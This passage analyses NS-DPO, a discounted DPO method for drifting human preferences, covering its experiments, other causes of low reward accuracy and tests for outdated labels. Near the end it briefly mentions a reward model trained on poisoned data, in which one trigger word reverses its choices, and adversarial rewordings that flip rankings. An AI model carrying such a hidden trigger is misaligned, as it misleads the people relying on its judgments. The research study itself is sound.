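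Halving this upper bound on the shortfall takes 16 times as many labels, compared with 4 times under standard results for fixed preferences. The extra labels must also come from more time steps, because the number per step is limited. The proof does not cover fine-tuning a full language model, where the features change during training.

### Choosing how fast to forget

The theory of NS-DPO recommends a discount factor of

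$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

The more preferences drift, the smaller γ should be, because a smaller γ makes forgetting faster. In the synthetic experiments, preferences depended on eight features and drifted by a total of about 3.1, so the formula gives γ ≈ 0.94.

Russac and colleagues treat a discount factor γ as roughly equivalent to a window of log(T)/(1 - γ) steps. Labels older than that have a weight of at most about 1/T. In the Helpful and Harmless experiments, Son and colleagues set γ so that this window is as long as the time since the change point, which gives γ ≈ 0.76 for a change at step 81. A developer with real data would usually have to estimate when preferences changed, or choose γ by testing several values on recent labels kept out of both training and the final test.

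Mazzetto and Upfal offer a way to choose a window without knowing the drift. Their algorithm starts with the most recent example and keeps doubling the window until the last r examples and the last 2r differ by more than sampling error could plausibly explain. If there was no drift, the guarantee is almost as good as if this had been known in advance. The comparison is difficult because it has to cover every model that the learner might choose. Mazzetto and Upfal show how to do this for binary classification and linear regression, which are much simpler than training a language model.

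Both windows and discounting treat age as the only sign that a label is out of date. When ρ is 0.2, 80% of the pairs keep the same preferred response, so most of the old labels that lose weight are still correct. *PEARL* proposes selective forgetting for this case, in which only some preferences change.

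## Experiments in which the labels were changed on purpose

A stationary method that learned the old preferences perfectly would score 1 - ρ on recent labels, where ρ is the share of changed pairs. Son and colleagues ran four experiments that help show how close real training comes to this score. In each one, they chose the old and new preferences and when the change happened. The training labels covered 100 time steps, and the test labels came from step 101.

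| Experiment | Old preferences | New preferences | Timing of the change | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | One set of reward weights | Another set of reward weights | Gradual, steps 34 to 66 | 2,000 |
| Survey answers | United States | Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradual, middle third of the steps | 10,000 |
| UltraFeedback | PairRM, a reward model | ArmoRM, another reward model | Sudden, at step 51, 66 or 81 | 10,000 |
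| Helpful and Harmless | A helpfulness score | A safety score | Sudden, or gradual from step 33 to 66 | 15,000 |

The last three experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The researchers trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Before preference training, they fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses in the dataset and used the result as the reference model for every method. They compared NS-DPO with ordinary DPO, IPO and tDPO, which adds the time step to the prompt.

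### Synthetic preferences

In the synthetic experiment, a prompt is a list of four random numbers between 0 and 1, and a response is one of 16 numbered options. Each number x in the prompt gives option a two features:

$$(a+1)\cos(\pi x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sin(\pi x)}{a+1}$$

The reward is the sum of the four cosine features up to step 33 and the sum of the four sine features from step 67. In between, the weight on the cosines falls smoothly from 1 to 0 while the weight on the sines rises from 0 to 1. The researchers drew 20 training pairs per step and 100 test pairs, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

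DPO scored lowest. NS-DPO stayed above 80% for every discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.97, but began to behave like DPO as γ got closer to 1. NS-DPO probably worked across this range partly because the task is simple. With γ = 0.5, the training data are equivalent to only about three steps of equally weighted labels, or 60 pairs, but the model has only eight parameters to learn. With γ = 0.97, labels from after the change carry about 68% of the total weight, compared with 34% under equal weighting.

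With smaller values of γ, training took more steps to reach the same accuracy. Discounting also shrinks the gradients, which would slow training on its own, so the researchers rescaled them for each method. A sliding window of 10 steps reached about the same accuracy as one of 33 steps but took longer.

DPO's low score does not show that it learned the old preferences, because old labels were not in the majority. About a third of the labels came from before the change, a third from during it and a third from after it. The score would also be hard to interpret if DPO had learned the old preferences perfectly, because it would then be about 50%, the same as random guessing. The sines are never negative, so the new reward always favours the option with the lower number. The old reward favours the higher number for about half of all prompts, so the two disagree on about half the pairs.

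Old labels had more influence than their share of the data because they were more one-sided. For options 5 and 12, the new rewards differ by at most 0.36, so at most 59% of new labels favour the better option. The old rewards for these options usually differ by more than 5, in which case over 99% of old labels favour the option with the higher old reward.

### Survey answers that move between countries

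The second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a public dataset of survey questions about global issues and how people in different countries answered them. Son and colleagues made a pair from every two answers to a question and set the preference probability from the share of people who chose each answer. If 45% of Americans chose answer A and 15% chose answer B, a label favours A with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

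The researchers drew labels from American opinion in the first 33 steps and from opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil in the last 33. In the steps between, they used a mixture that shifted from American opinion to the other country's. The test questions did not appear in training.

NS-DPO scored above 60% for all three countries, while the stationary methods scored around 55%. Even NS-DPO's scores were modest, partly because the labels were random draws from divided opinion, so no model could predict them perfectly.

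The researchers kept only answers whose probability differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. This guarantees that opinion shifts, but not that the preference reverses. If 85% of American labels and 65% of German labels favour an answer, both countries prefer the same response and the pair is unchanged. So ρ could be well below 1 in this experiment.

A stationary method that pools these labels learns a blend of two countries' opinions. Suppose each country supplies half the labels, and 70% of the American labels favour answer A. If 40% of the German labels also favour A, the pooled figure is 55% and the model learns the American choice. If only 20% do, the pooled figure is 45% and the model learns the German choice. One might expect a blend like this to reach 55% accuracy on German labels, so that score is weak evidence that the model learned American opinions in particular.

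The researchers' explanation of this result is more cautious than their general claim about outdated preferences. They attribute the gap mainly to stationary methods failing to learn efficiently from the later time steps, which NS-DPO weights much more heavily. With γ = 0.95, the last third of the labels carries about 82% of the weight and the first third about 3%.

tDPO did not do significantly better than ordinary DPO. It had about 100 pairs for each time step, which is not much evidence for working out how a number in the prompt should change an opinion. Adding dates to the data was not enough to fix the problem, at least with this model and this amount of training.

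### UltraFeedback with labels from two reward models

For the third experiment, Son and colleagues took prompts and responses from UltraFeedback and had two reward models label them. PairRM compares two responses side by side, while ArmoRM combines scores for several qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. They gave each training pair a random time step, then used PairRM's labels for pairs from before the change point and ArmoRM's for later pairs. ArmoRM also labelled the 500 test pairs.

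A change at step 51, 66 or 81 means that 50%, 65% or 80% of the training labels are old. The researchers also tested values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 for ρ, which here is the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagree.

NS-DPO scored above 50% in every case. DPO's accuracy fell as ρ rose, and the gap between the two methods was larger when the change came later. Across this experiment and the one on Helpful and Harmless, the largest gaps were about 20 percentage points. When ρ was 0.7 or lower, NS-DPO and DPO scored about the same.

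Sampling error is too small to explain a 20-point gap. Even if each model were right on exactly the pairs that the other got wrong, the 95% interval for the difference on 500 test pairs would be about ±9 points. The similarity of the scores at lower values of ρ is less certain, since a real difference of a few points could easily go undetected.

If NS-DPO always scored above 50% and was never more than 20 points ahead of DPO, then DPO never fell below about 30%. That is well above what a perfect learner of the old preferences would have scored, which is 10% when ρ was 0.9 and 0% when it was 1.0.

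When ρ = 1.0, the two reward models disagree on every pair, so any answer that is wrong by ArmoRM's labels is right by PairRM's. If this was also true of the test pairs, a DPO score of 30% would mean that the model agreed with PairRM's old labels 70% of the time, and a score of 45% would mean 55% agreement, only slightly better than guessing.

Son and colleagues describe ρ as the percentage of training pairs with flipped preferences. They do not state the percentage for the test set, which determines the predicted score.

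The similar scores at ρ = 0.7 are hard to reconcile with the predicted score of 1 - ρ. If 80% of the labels are old, a perfect stationary learner should score 30%, while a perfect learner of the current preferences should score 100%. A shift of this size reverses the preferred response on 70% of the pairs, although the researchers treat it as not significant.

The most likely explanation is that the model could not tell which pairs had changed. Pairs on which PairRM and ArmoRM disagree need not have a topic or style in common. If a model treats all pairs alike, what matters is how many of all the training labels match current preferences. New labels always match, and old labels match on unchanged pairs, so the share is 1 - αρ, where α is the share of old labels:

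| Share of changed pairs (ρ) | Change at step 51 | Change at step 66 | Change at step 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 55% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 42% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 53% | 38% | 24% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 35% | 20% |

When more than 50% of the labels match current preferences, the old labels act mostly as noise, and the model can still learn the current preferences. When the share is well below 50%, the model tends to learn the reverse. This share fits the reported pattern better than 1 - ρ does. When ρ is 0.5, most labels match current preferences wherever the change point is, and the lowest shares in the table are for high ρ and a late change, where the gaps were largest.

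This does not explain why NS-DPO has no clear lead over DPO when ρ is 0.7 and the change comes at step 81. In that setting, NS-DPO's weighting raises the share of matching labels from 44% to about 75%, which should have given it a clear lead.

### From helpfulness to safety

The fourth experiment used harmless-base, a part of the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Helpfulness and safety conflict in some of its requests. In the researchers' example, someone asks how best to rob a store, and a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. Son and colleagues used ArmoRM's helpfulness score to choose the old labels and its separate safety score to choose the new ones. They tested on 2,000 pairs.

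The experiments with a sudden change used ρ values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and varied the change point. NS-DPO did better than both DPO and IPO as the change point moved closer to the present, and its lead grew.

On Helpful and Harmless, NS-DPO outperformed DPO even at ρ = 0.7, where the two had tied on UltraFeedback. One possible reason is that changed pairs are easier to recognise when they involve a dangerous request and a response that complies with it. Another is the choice of γ. After a change at step 81, new labels carried about 65% of the weight on UltraFeedback, where γ was always 0.95, and more than 99% on Helpful and Harmless, where the researchers set γ from the change point.

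NS-DPO therefore had an advantage, because its γ was set using the time at which preferences changed. But it also had much less data to learn from. With the γ for a change at step 81, about 0.76, the 15,000 training pairs are equivalent to only about 1,100 equally weighted ones. NS-DPO still beat methods that made full use of all 15,000, which suggests that the old labels substantially hurt those methods' performance.

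The researchers also tested a gradual change. Labels followed the helpfulness score up to about step 33 and the safety score from step 66. In between, they followed a mixture of the two that was meant to shift steadily towards safety. In the May 2025 version of the paper, the formula for this mixture appears to have its two weights reversed. As printed, it would make the labels jump to pure safety at step 33, drift back towards helpfulness and jump to safety again at step 66. This is probably a misprint, since the researchers describe the change as gradual. With either formula, all the labels from the last 35 steps follow the safety score.

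When the change was gradual, NS-DPO's accuracy was more than 10 points higher than DPO's, although it depended on γ. As in the survey experiment, only about a third of the labels reflected only the old preferences, so DPO may have been less accurate because it learned a blend of the two scores.

### A control without drift

To check whether NS-DPO had done better for some reason unrelated to drift, Son and colleagues compared it with DPO on a version of UltraFeedback in which ArmoRM supplied every label, so preferences never changed. The two methods performed equally well.

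This result is some of the best evidence in the paper that NS-DPO's lead in the other experiments came from the changed labels. If discounting improved training in general, NS-DPO should have been ahead here too.

The control also shows that the noise added by discounting did little harm in this case. Son and colleagues conclude more generally in the abstract that NS-DPO works under drift "without sacrificing performance in stationary cases", but one dataset is weak evidence for this. The harm could well be noticeable with a smaller dataset, or with the stronger discounting they used on Helpful and Harmless.

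### Did the baselines learn the old preferences?

Son and colleagues take the baselines' low scores after a late change as evidence that stationary algorithms "learn the old preference distribution".

The experiments are good evidence that old labels caused the low scores. The researchers introduced the drift themselves, the baselines did worse when more pairs changed and when the change came later, and the gap disappeared when there was no drift.

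A baseline can score low without having learned the old preferences, because contradictory labels can also leave a model with a blend of old and new preferences or with no clear preference. On UltraFeedback, for example, a change at step 51 makes exactly half the labels old, so the old and new labels cancel out on changed pairs. If a stationary method then got half of these pairs right by chance and every unchanged pair right, it would score only 55% when ρ is 0.9, even though the model would not prefer the old responses.

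Scores clearly below 50% are better evidence that a model still reflects outdated preferences, because in an experiment with only two sets of preferences, the old set is the obvious explanation. The survey baselines score around 55%, so they don't provide this evidence.

A direct test would have taken little extra work. The researchers could have used PairRM to label the same 500 test pairs and checked whether DPO agreed with PairRM more often than with ArmoRM. They could also have reported accuracy separately for changed and unchanged pairs. If DPO scores 50% when ρ is 0.7, it might be right on 90% of the unchanged pairs and 33% of the changed ones, which would mean that it had kept the old preference on two thirds of the changed pairs. Or it might be right on 50% of each and have learned nothing. The paper does not report either check.

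Reward accuracy may also miss some of the old preferences in these models. The reference model had already been fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the dataset. If these followed the drifting labels, most of them were old choices whenever the change came late. The implicit reward measures only how the policy has changed from the reference model, so an NS-DPO policy could score well on recent labels while still giving the old choice the higher probability. Ranking accuracy would show this, but the researchers report only reward accuracy for the language models.

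### Real dates and newer models

None of the four experiments follows people whose preferences changed over time. The survey answers came from real people, but the "change" was a switch from one country's answers to another's. In the UltraFeedback and Helpful and Harmless experiments, reward models supplied both the old and the new preferences.

In a summary for general readers, Son and colleagues give a more natural example, a question whose answer could be very different in 2020 and 2025: "How good are the large language models (LLMs) in solving math questions?" Here new facts make the old answer wrong, and a model might recognise it as outdated from what it learned before preference training. Their experiments do not test this kind of change.

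*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar problem with research that uses people's moral judgments to align AI. These studies often collect each person's judgments in a single session and treat them as stable. Asking the same people again over a longer period can show whether and how their preferences change. Labels collected this way would test NS-DPO much more realistically, but the researchers would no longer know in advance which pairs had changed.

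Llama-2-7b-chat is also more than three years old, and it is hard to predict how a current model would do. A more capable model might make better use of the dates in tDPO's prompts. It might also be better at recognising which kinds of pairs had changed. If it were trained with ordinary DPO on mostly old labels, this could lower its score on recent labels, because it would learn the old preferences on those pairs more accurately.

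Later papers have taken up discounting or studied drift in other ways. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) lists NS-DPO among the proposed improvements to DPO. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies exponential weights to the turns of a conversation, so a user's earlier preferences count for less than their current ones. Its analysis has the same trade-off as NS-DPO, with a shorter memory working best when preferences change faster.

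*PEARL* also simulates drift, but its results are not directly comparable because it measures average reward instead of reward accuracy. In its main experiments, some users' ratings suddenly reverse, so that the option they liked most becomes the one they like least. In a more gradual version, 75% of users change their preferences over three rounds of training and then keep the new ones for seven more. Every method's average reward dropped sharply during the change. By the tenth round, PEARL was 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method, which always chooses the option that currently looks best. PEARL had explored more while preferences were changing, and the information it gathered raised its reward once they settled.

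## Other causes of a low score

Many things besides outdated training labels can lower a model's score on recent pairs. Some can only pull it towards 50%, while others can lower it to well below that.

### Random or disputed test labels

Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer the formatted plan for better sleep to the single sentence about bedtimes, and the test label comes from one of them at random. A model that gives the plan the higher reward has a 70% chance of matching the label. No model can do better on pairs like this one. If p is the probability that a new label favours the first response, the best possible accuracy on the pair is the larger of p and 1 - p. The accuracy ceiling of a test set is the average over its pairs:

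$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

For three pairs with p equal to 0.95, 0.30 and 0.55, the ceiling is (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.55)/3, or about 73%.

Disagreement also limits how low a score can go. A model that ranked every pair against the majority would still match some labels and score 1 - C, here 27%. If a model sides with the majority on a share a of the pairs, and its mistakes are equally common on close and one-sided pairs, its expected score is

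$$\text{score} = aC + (1-a)(1-C)$$

The expected score is above 50% whenever a is above one half, however much people disagree. Random disagreement among test labellers can therefore make a good model look mediocre, but it cannot push the model's score below 50% except through sampling error.

Estimating the ceiling requires several labels per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets that have them, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3, and estimates p as the share of annotators who chose a response. With few annotators per pair, this method overestimates the ceiling. If people are evenly split on a pair and three of them label it, at least two must agree, so the majority's share averages 75% when the true ceiling is 50%.

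The rate A at which two annotators agree on the same pair is a more reliable guide to the accuracy ceiling, which lies between A and (1 + √(2A - 1))/2. If annotators agree on 70% of pairs, the ceiling is between 70% and about 82%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a study in which even experienced human moderators disagreed substantially about the same content.

The ceiling matters most for the survey experiment, where NS-DPO scored above 60% and the stationary methods around 55% after training on randomly drawn labels. Son and colleagues describe the test set as the last time step of the same dataset, which suggests they drew its labels at random too, but they do not say so.

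Test labels were apparently not drawn at random in every experiment. In the synthetic one, most options have similar rewards after the change, so randomly drawn test labels would have limited accuracy to about 62%. NS-DPO scored above 80%, so those labels must have marked the option with the higher true reward.

If the survey's test labels were random draws, the ceiling on accuracy could be low. For a pair of answers that 45% and 15% of Germans chose, the ceiling would be 75%. It would be 60% for answers with 30% and 20%, and 53% for answers with 40% and 35%. The average of these three ceilings is 63%.

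With a ceiling of 65%, a score of 60% would mean that the model chose the same response as the German majority on about 83% of pairs, and a score of 55% would mean about 67%. These figures would be lower if the model's mistakes were mainly on close pairs, where each mistake lowers the score less. Even so, 60% might be a fairly good result. If the test labels instead recorded the majority's choice, the ceiling would be 100% and 60% would be a weak result.

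Disputed labels do not explain the low scores on UltraFeedback and on Helpful and Harmless. One reward model's fixed scores determined every test label in both datasets, so an accuracy of 100% was possible.

### Random errors in the training labels

Annotators sometimes mark the wrong response by accident. If they do this at random on a share ε (epsilon) of the training pairs, the probability that a label favours the better response falls from p to

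$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If one response is preferred with probability p = 0.9 and a random fraction ε = 0.3 of labels are flipped, the probability that it is labeled as preferred falls to 0.66. The best-fitting reward margin shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7 but stays positive, so the ideal choice doesn't change as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a related result for DPO, IPO and similar methods after a limited amount of training. They assume that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each preferred answer. With N training pairs, the error stays near zero up to a noise rate of

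$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2}-O\!\left(\frac{2+\kappa}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

Here κ (kappa) measures how tight the clusters are. The square root is about 0.08 for 1,000 pairs and 0.01 for 100,000, so a larger dataset tolerates a noise rate closer to one half. Looser clusters need more data. When exactly half the labels are wrong, the expected error is one half for any dataset.

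Real datasets may contain a lot of noise. Im and Li cite two studies that estimate it at more than 25% in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. If a test set had random errors in 25% of its labels, a model that always chose the better response would score 75%.

Models can still learn from noisy labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which 33.6% of 300,000 training labels differed from the noiseless ones. The results followed the same scaling trend as without noise, though slightly less closely. The researchers suspect that noisy labels require more data before the errors average out.

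Random errors do more visible harm when there is less data. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes small networks trained on increasingly noisy comparisons and tested on a clean set. As the noise increased, the networks made worse choices on average and their results varied more. A single training run might therefore score below 50% by chance, but the average over repeated runs would be 50% or higher.

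Outdated labels can bring even the average accuracy below 50%, because they can outnumber the new labels on pairs where the preference has changed. Careless annotators would have the same effect only if they chose the wrong response more than half the time.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) distinguishes label noise that affects all pairs equally from label noise that depends on the pair. Preference drift, which stationary methods treat as label noise, is the second kind because it makes old labels wrong only where preferences have changed.

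Annotators' shared mistakes are also more common on some pairs than others. Suppose hurried annotators choose the wrong response on 10% of ordinary pairs but on 70% of pairs where the wrong response sounds more confident. If a fifth of the pairs are of this kind, only 22% of all labels are wrong, yet a model that can recognise these pairs learns to prefer the wrong response on them. It would score below 50% on a test set of mostly such pairs labelled by careful experts, even though nobody's preferences had changed. If the same hurried annotators labelled the test set, learning their mistake would raise the model's score.

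### The weakness of implicit rewards

Son and colleagues measured reward accuracy with implicit rewards, which often generalise worse than separate reward models. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, training both kinds from the same language models, which had 2 or 7 billion parameters. On test pairs from the same source as the training data, both were about equally accurate. On data from other sources, the separate reward models were more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. Across five settings with such shifts, implicit rewards were 3% less accurate on average and at most 7% less accurate.

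*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how each kind of model calculates a reward. A separate reward model applies its final layer to a hidden representation, a list of numbers that encodes the whole response and much of its meaning. When training raises the reward of a preferred response, it tends to raise the rewards of responses with similar representations too, even if they use different words.

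An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token in a response. The probabilities of all possible tokens at a position add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely leaves less probability for alternatives such as "Certainly". Training on a preferred response can therefore lower the implicit reward of another response that means the same thing.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement, then trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models. Both kinds scored 100% on the original responses. On paraphrases, the separate reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit reward models scored about 2%.

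This is the clearest evidence that a score can be very low without drift. People's preferred answer was the same and only the words were different, but a developer who saw 2% on new data might reasonably have concluded that preferences had reversed.

The experiment is an extreme case, with only eight training responses. The same researchers also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two larger datasets, UltraFeedback and RewardMATH, a collection of mathematics problems:

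| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

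The accuracy of implicit rewards fell as low as about 50% on these datasets. After training on UltraFeedback, they were more accurate than separate reward models on new data in mathematics and code. However, they were about 10 points less accurate on test pairs from the same source as the training data, where Lin and colleagues had found no clear difference.

Razin and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified case, implicit rewards have an accuracy of exactly 50%. They assume every response is a single token, the hidden representations stay fixed, and the test responses are tokens that never appeared in training. Training then changes the rewards of any two unseen tokens by the same amount. The rewards start equal, so every test pair remains a tie, which counts as half correct.

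Another proposed explanation was that implicit rewards are less accurate because the policy must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The researchers tested this with the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, because checking such a route is much easier than finding one. The implicit rewards were higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, even though the policy could not produce any correct routes.

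The weakness of implicit rewards could have lowered all the scores in the survey experiment, whose test questions and answer options were absent from the training data. But it cannot easily explain why NS-DPO outperformed DPO, because both methods use implicit rewards.

### New prompts and new kinds of response

Recent labels are usually for recent prompts and responses. Users ask for new things, and newer models write differently. A reward model trained on labels for 2023 chat answers may do badly on labels from 2026 because the answers differ from those in its training data, even if people judge them by the same standards as before.

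Lin and colleagues tested new prompts and new responses separately. For new prompts, they trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles that the same people had labelled. For new responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, had newer models write the responses, and had GPT-4 label them using the dataset's original procedure. Implicit rewards were less accurate than separate reward models in both tests.

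A reward model's score usually falls towards 50% on an unfamiliar subject, because the model has learned nothing useful about it. For example, the reward models trained on mathematics scored 50 to 52% on chat and code.

The score can fall further if the model relies on a shortcut. Suppose people always prefer the more accurate answer, which is also the longer one in 80% of the training pairs. A model could learn to favour length instead. If newer assistants pad their weaker answers, so that the longer answer is more accurate in only 30% of recent pairs, this model will score 30% on them. That result looks just like a change in taste from long answers to short ones, even though people still prefer accuracy.

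*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports a shortcut of this kind in a popular benchmark. In its mathematics pairs, the correct solution always gave the final answer in a box and the incorrect one always gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered the accuracy of some reward models from over 95% to as low as 73%. These models relied partly on the format, but they also used the mathematics enough to stay well above chance.

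Son and colleagues avoided this problem on UltraFeedback and on Helpful and Harmless by assigning the pairs to time steps at random. Their old and new labels therefore covered the same kinds of prompts and responses, which is rarely true of real data.

### Different groups of raters

A change in the mix of raters can also push a score well below 50%. Suppose engineers prefer a short technical answer and beginners prefer a longer explanation. If 70% of the training labels come from engineers, a stationary method learns to favour the short answer. If 70% of the test labels come from beginners, the model scores 30% on these pairs, where the highest possible accuracy is 70%.

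The overall score falls further when the groups disagree more often. If they disagree on a fifth of the pairs and the model is right on all the others, the model scores 86%. The score falls below 50% only if the groups disagree on many pairs and the mix of raters has changed a lot.

Son and colleagues count such a change as drift, but the old labels still describe what engineers want, so they are not outdated in the way that a new vegetarian's earlier choice of chicken is. Giving the old labels less weight would improve the score on the new labels but might make the assistant worse for engineers who still use it.

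Retraining on the new group's labels would not settle whose preferences should count. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* points out that fixed reward models degrade when new annotators have preferences unlike any in the training data, and proposes inferring each person's reward from a few examples of their choices. But it proves that, in the simple model it analyses, choices alone can be insufficient to infer a person's reward, even with unlimited examples.

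*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that labels show which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by a reward difference of 2, and 40% prefer answer B by a difference of 5. About 53% of the labels will favour A, but the average reward favours B, because 0.4 × 5 is more than 0.6 × 2. A model that chose B to maximise average reward would be doing what its developers intended, but it would score about 47% on such pairs, slightly below chance.

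The researchers propose recording how long each rater takes to decide, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. They prove that choices and response times together are enough to recover the average preference, even if each anonymous rater labels only one pair. On simulated data and an existing dataset of people's choices between earlier and later rewards, their method did about as well as a version given information it would normally have to estimate. The standard method, which uses choices alone, stopped improving at a fixed level of error. Standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

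### Changes in wording

Small changes in wording can reverse a reward model's ranking of two responses even when the meaning stays the same. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines this failure as ranking a pair correctly in its original form but incorrectly after an edit that would not change a person's preference.

The researchers looked for such edits in several ways. In one, they found the words with the most influence on the reward and had GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, repeating this until the reward model's choice reversed. In another, they added a warning that the better answer might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence calling the worse answer helpful and safe. For a question about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the reward model preferred the correct answer, August 2, 1776, until they added these sentences. They also tested a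 model trained on deliberately poisoned data, which made a single word in the prompt reverse its choices.

The reward models scored 0% on the edited pairs because the researchers started with pairs that the models ranked correctly and kept only the edits that reversed the ranking. The score therefore doesn't measure how often rewording causes errors. Item selection also contributes to below-chance scores on HorizonBench, a test of how well models keep up with changing preferences.

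Wu and colleagues better measure ordinary sensitivity to wording, because they did not select edits for causing model errors. They applied 28 kinds of edit to an existing benchmark, from paraphrases and typing errors to misleading comments in computer code. Plain paraphrasing lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of task. Across all the edits, accuracy on difficult chat pairs fell from 70.6% to 54.1%. Some of the more adversarial edits lowered the accuracy of leading reward models to well below 50%.

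Training a reward model to give similar rewards to paraphrases of the same text can reduce the problem. When Wu and colleagues did this, the loss of accuracy on difficult chat pairs fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and the model became less sensitive to other kinds of edits. However, its accuracy on the original pairs was about 4 points lower.

Ordinary changes in how people and models write are more like paraphrases than targeted attacks. Over a few years, they could plausibly lower a separate reward model's accuracy by several points. Implicit rewards may lose more accuracy because they depend more on the exact words.

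### Which causes can take a score below 50%

A model that reliably scores below 50% must have learned something that favors the wrong response on most of the test pairs. Random errors alone can only lower accuracy to about 50%, because a model with no useful signal is as likely to pick the right response as the wrong one.

| Cause | Can it bring the score reliably below 50%? |
|---|---|
| Random disagreement in test labels | No |
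| Random errors in training labels | Only if more than half the labels are wrong |
| Implicit rewards | Yes, if preferred test responses use words that training made less likely |
| New prompts or responses | Yes, if a shortcut that used to work now points to the wrong response |
| Different raters | Yes, if the majority reverses on most pairs |
| Changes in wording | Yes, mainly if someone chooses the edits to mislead the model |
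| Outdated labels | Yes, if they outweigh new labels and most test pairs have changed |

Any cause in the table could produce a score of 55%. A score of 30% on a large test set rules out purely random errors, but outdated labels are only one of several remaining explanations.

Only the labels changed in UltraFeedback and in Helpful and Harmless, so outdated labels remain the best explanation for any score clearly below 50% on those datasets. In a company's own data, the prompts, responses and raters may all have changed since the company collected the old labels, so a score of 30% would be much weaker evidence that users' preferences had changed.

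## Tests that separate outdated preferences from other errors

A developer who sees a score of 70% on this year's labels can't tell from that number alone whether the reward model has kept old preferences. Some extra labels and one or two more training runs can usually narrow down the cause.

### Scoring changed and unchanged pairs separately

Suppose people's preferred response has changed on 30% of the test pairs, so ρ = 0.3. Three models might score as follows:

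| Model | Unchanged pairs | Changed pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 95% | 85% | 92% |

Models A and B have the same overall score for different reasons. Model A has learned the old preferences perfectly, so giving old labels less weight should help it. Model B makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of pair, and the same change could make it worse because it would have less data to learn from.

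On changed pairs, the wrong response is always the one people used to prefer, so a model's accuracy on the new labels and its accuracy on the old labels add up to 100%. A model that guesses will pick the old answer half the time. Only an accuracy well below 50% on the new labels is therefore evidence of an outdated preference.

The fewer changed pairs a test set has, the further below 50% a model's accuracy on them must fall to distinguish outdated preferences from guessing. If 30% of pairs have changed (ρ = 0.3), a test set of 500 pairs has 150 changed pairs, and a model that guesses would score between 42% and 58% on them about 95% of the time. A test set of 100 pairs has only 30 changed pairs, and the range widens to 32% to 68%.

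Even a clearly low accuracy only shows how much old preferences outweigh new ones. A model that is right on 30% of changed pairs may hold the old preference on 70% of them and the new one on 30%, or it may hold the old preference on 40% and guess on the rest.

To find pairs on which preferences have changed, a developer can ask current raters to relabel held-out pairs from the old data. One old and one new label per pair are not enough, because people disagree even when preferences have not changed. If 70% of people preferred response A in both periods, an old and a new label drawn at random would still differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). When they differ, the new label is equally likely to favour either response, so a model that always sides with the majority would score 50% on these falsely "changed" pairs. Such pairs can hide an outdated preference by pulling the score towards 50%,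 but they cannot produce a score well below 50%.

Collecting several labels per pair in each period makes it easier to tell changed preferences from ordinary disagreement among raters. The developer can also have two groups of current raters label the same pairs. If the two groups disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the old labels, there is little evidence that preferences have changed.

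### Scoring the same model against old and new labels

A developer with both sets of labels can also compare the model's overall accuracy on each. Unchanged pairs add the same amount to both scores, so any difference comes from the changed pairs:

$$\text{accuracy on changed pairs} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}}}{2\rho}$$

Here A_new and A_old are the model's accuracies on all the test pairs with the new and the old labels. Model A scores 70% on the new labels and 100% on the old ones. Model B scores 70% and 58%, and model C scores 92% and 71%. The formula gives 0% for A, 70% for B and 85% for C, as in the table.

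The formula requires ρ, but the sign of the difference is informative without it. If a model agrees with the old labels more often than with the new ones, it must be right on fewer than half of the changed pairs.

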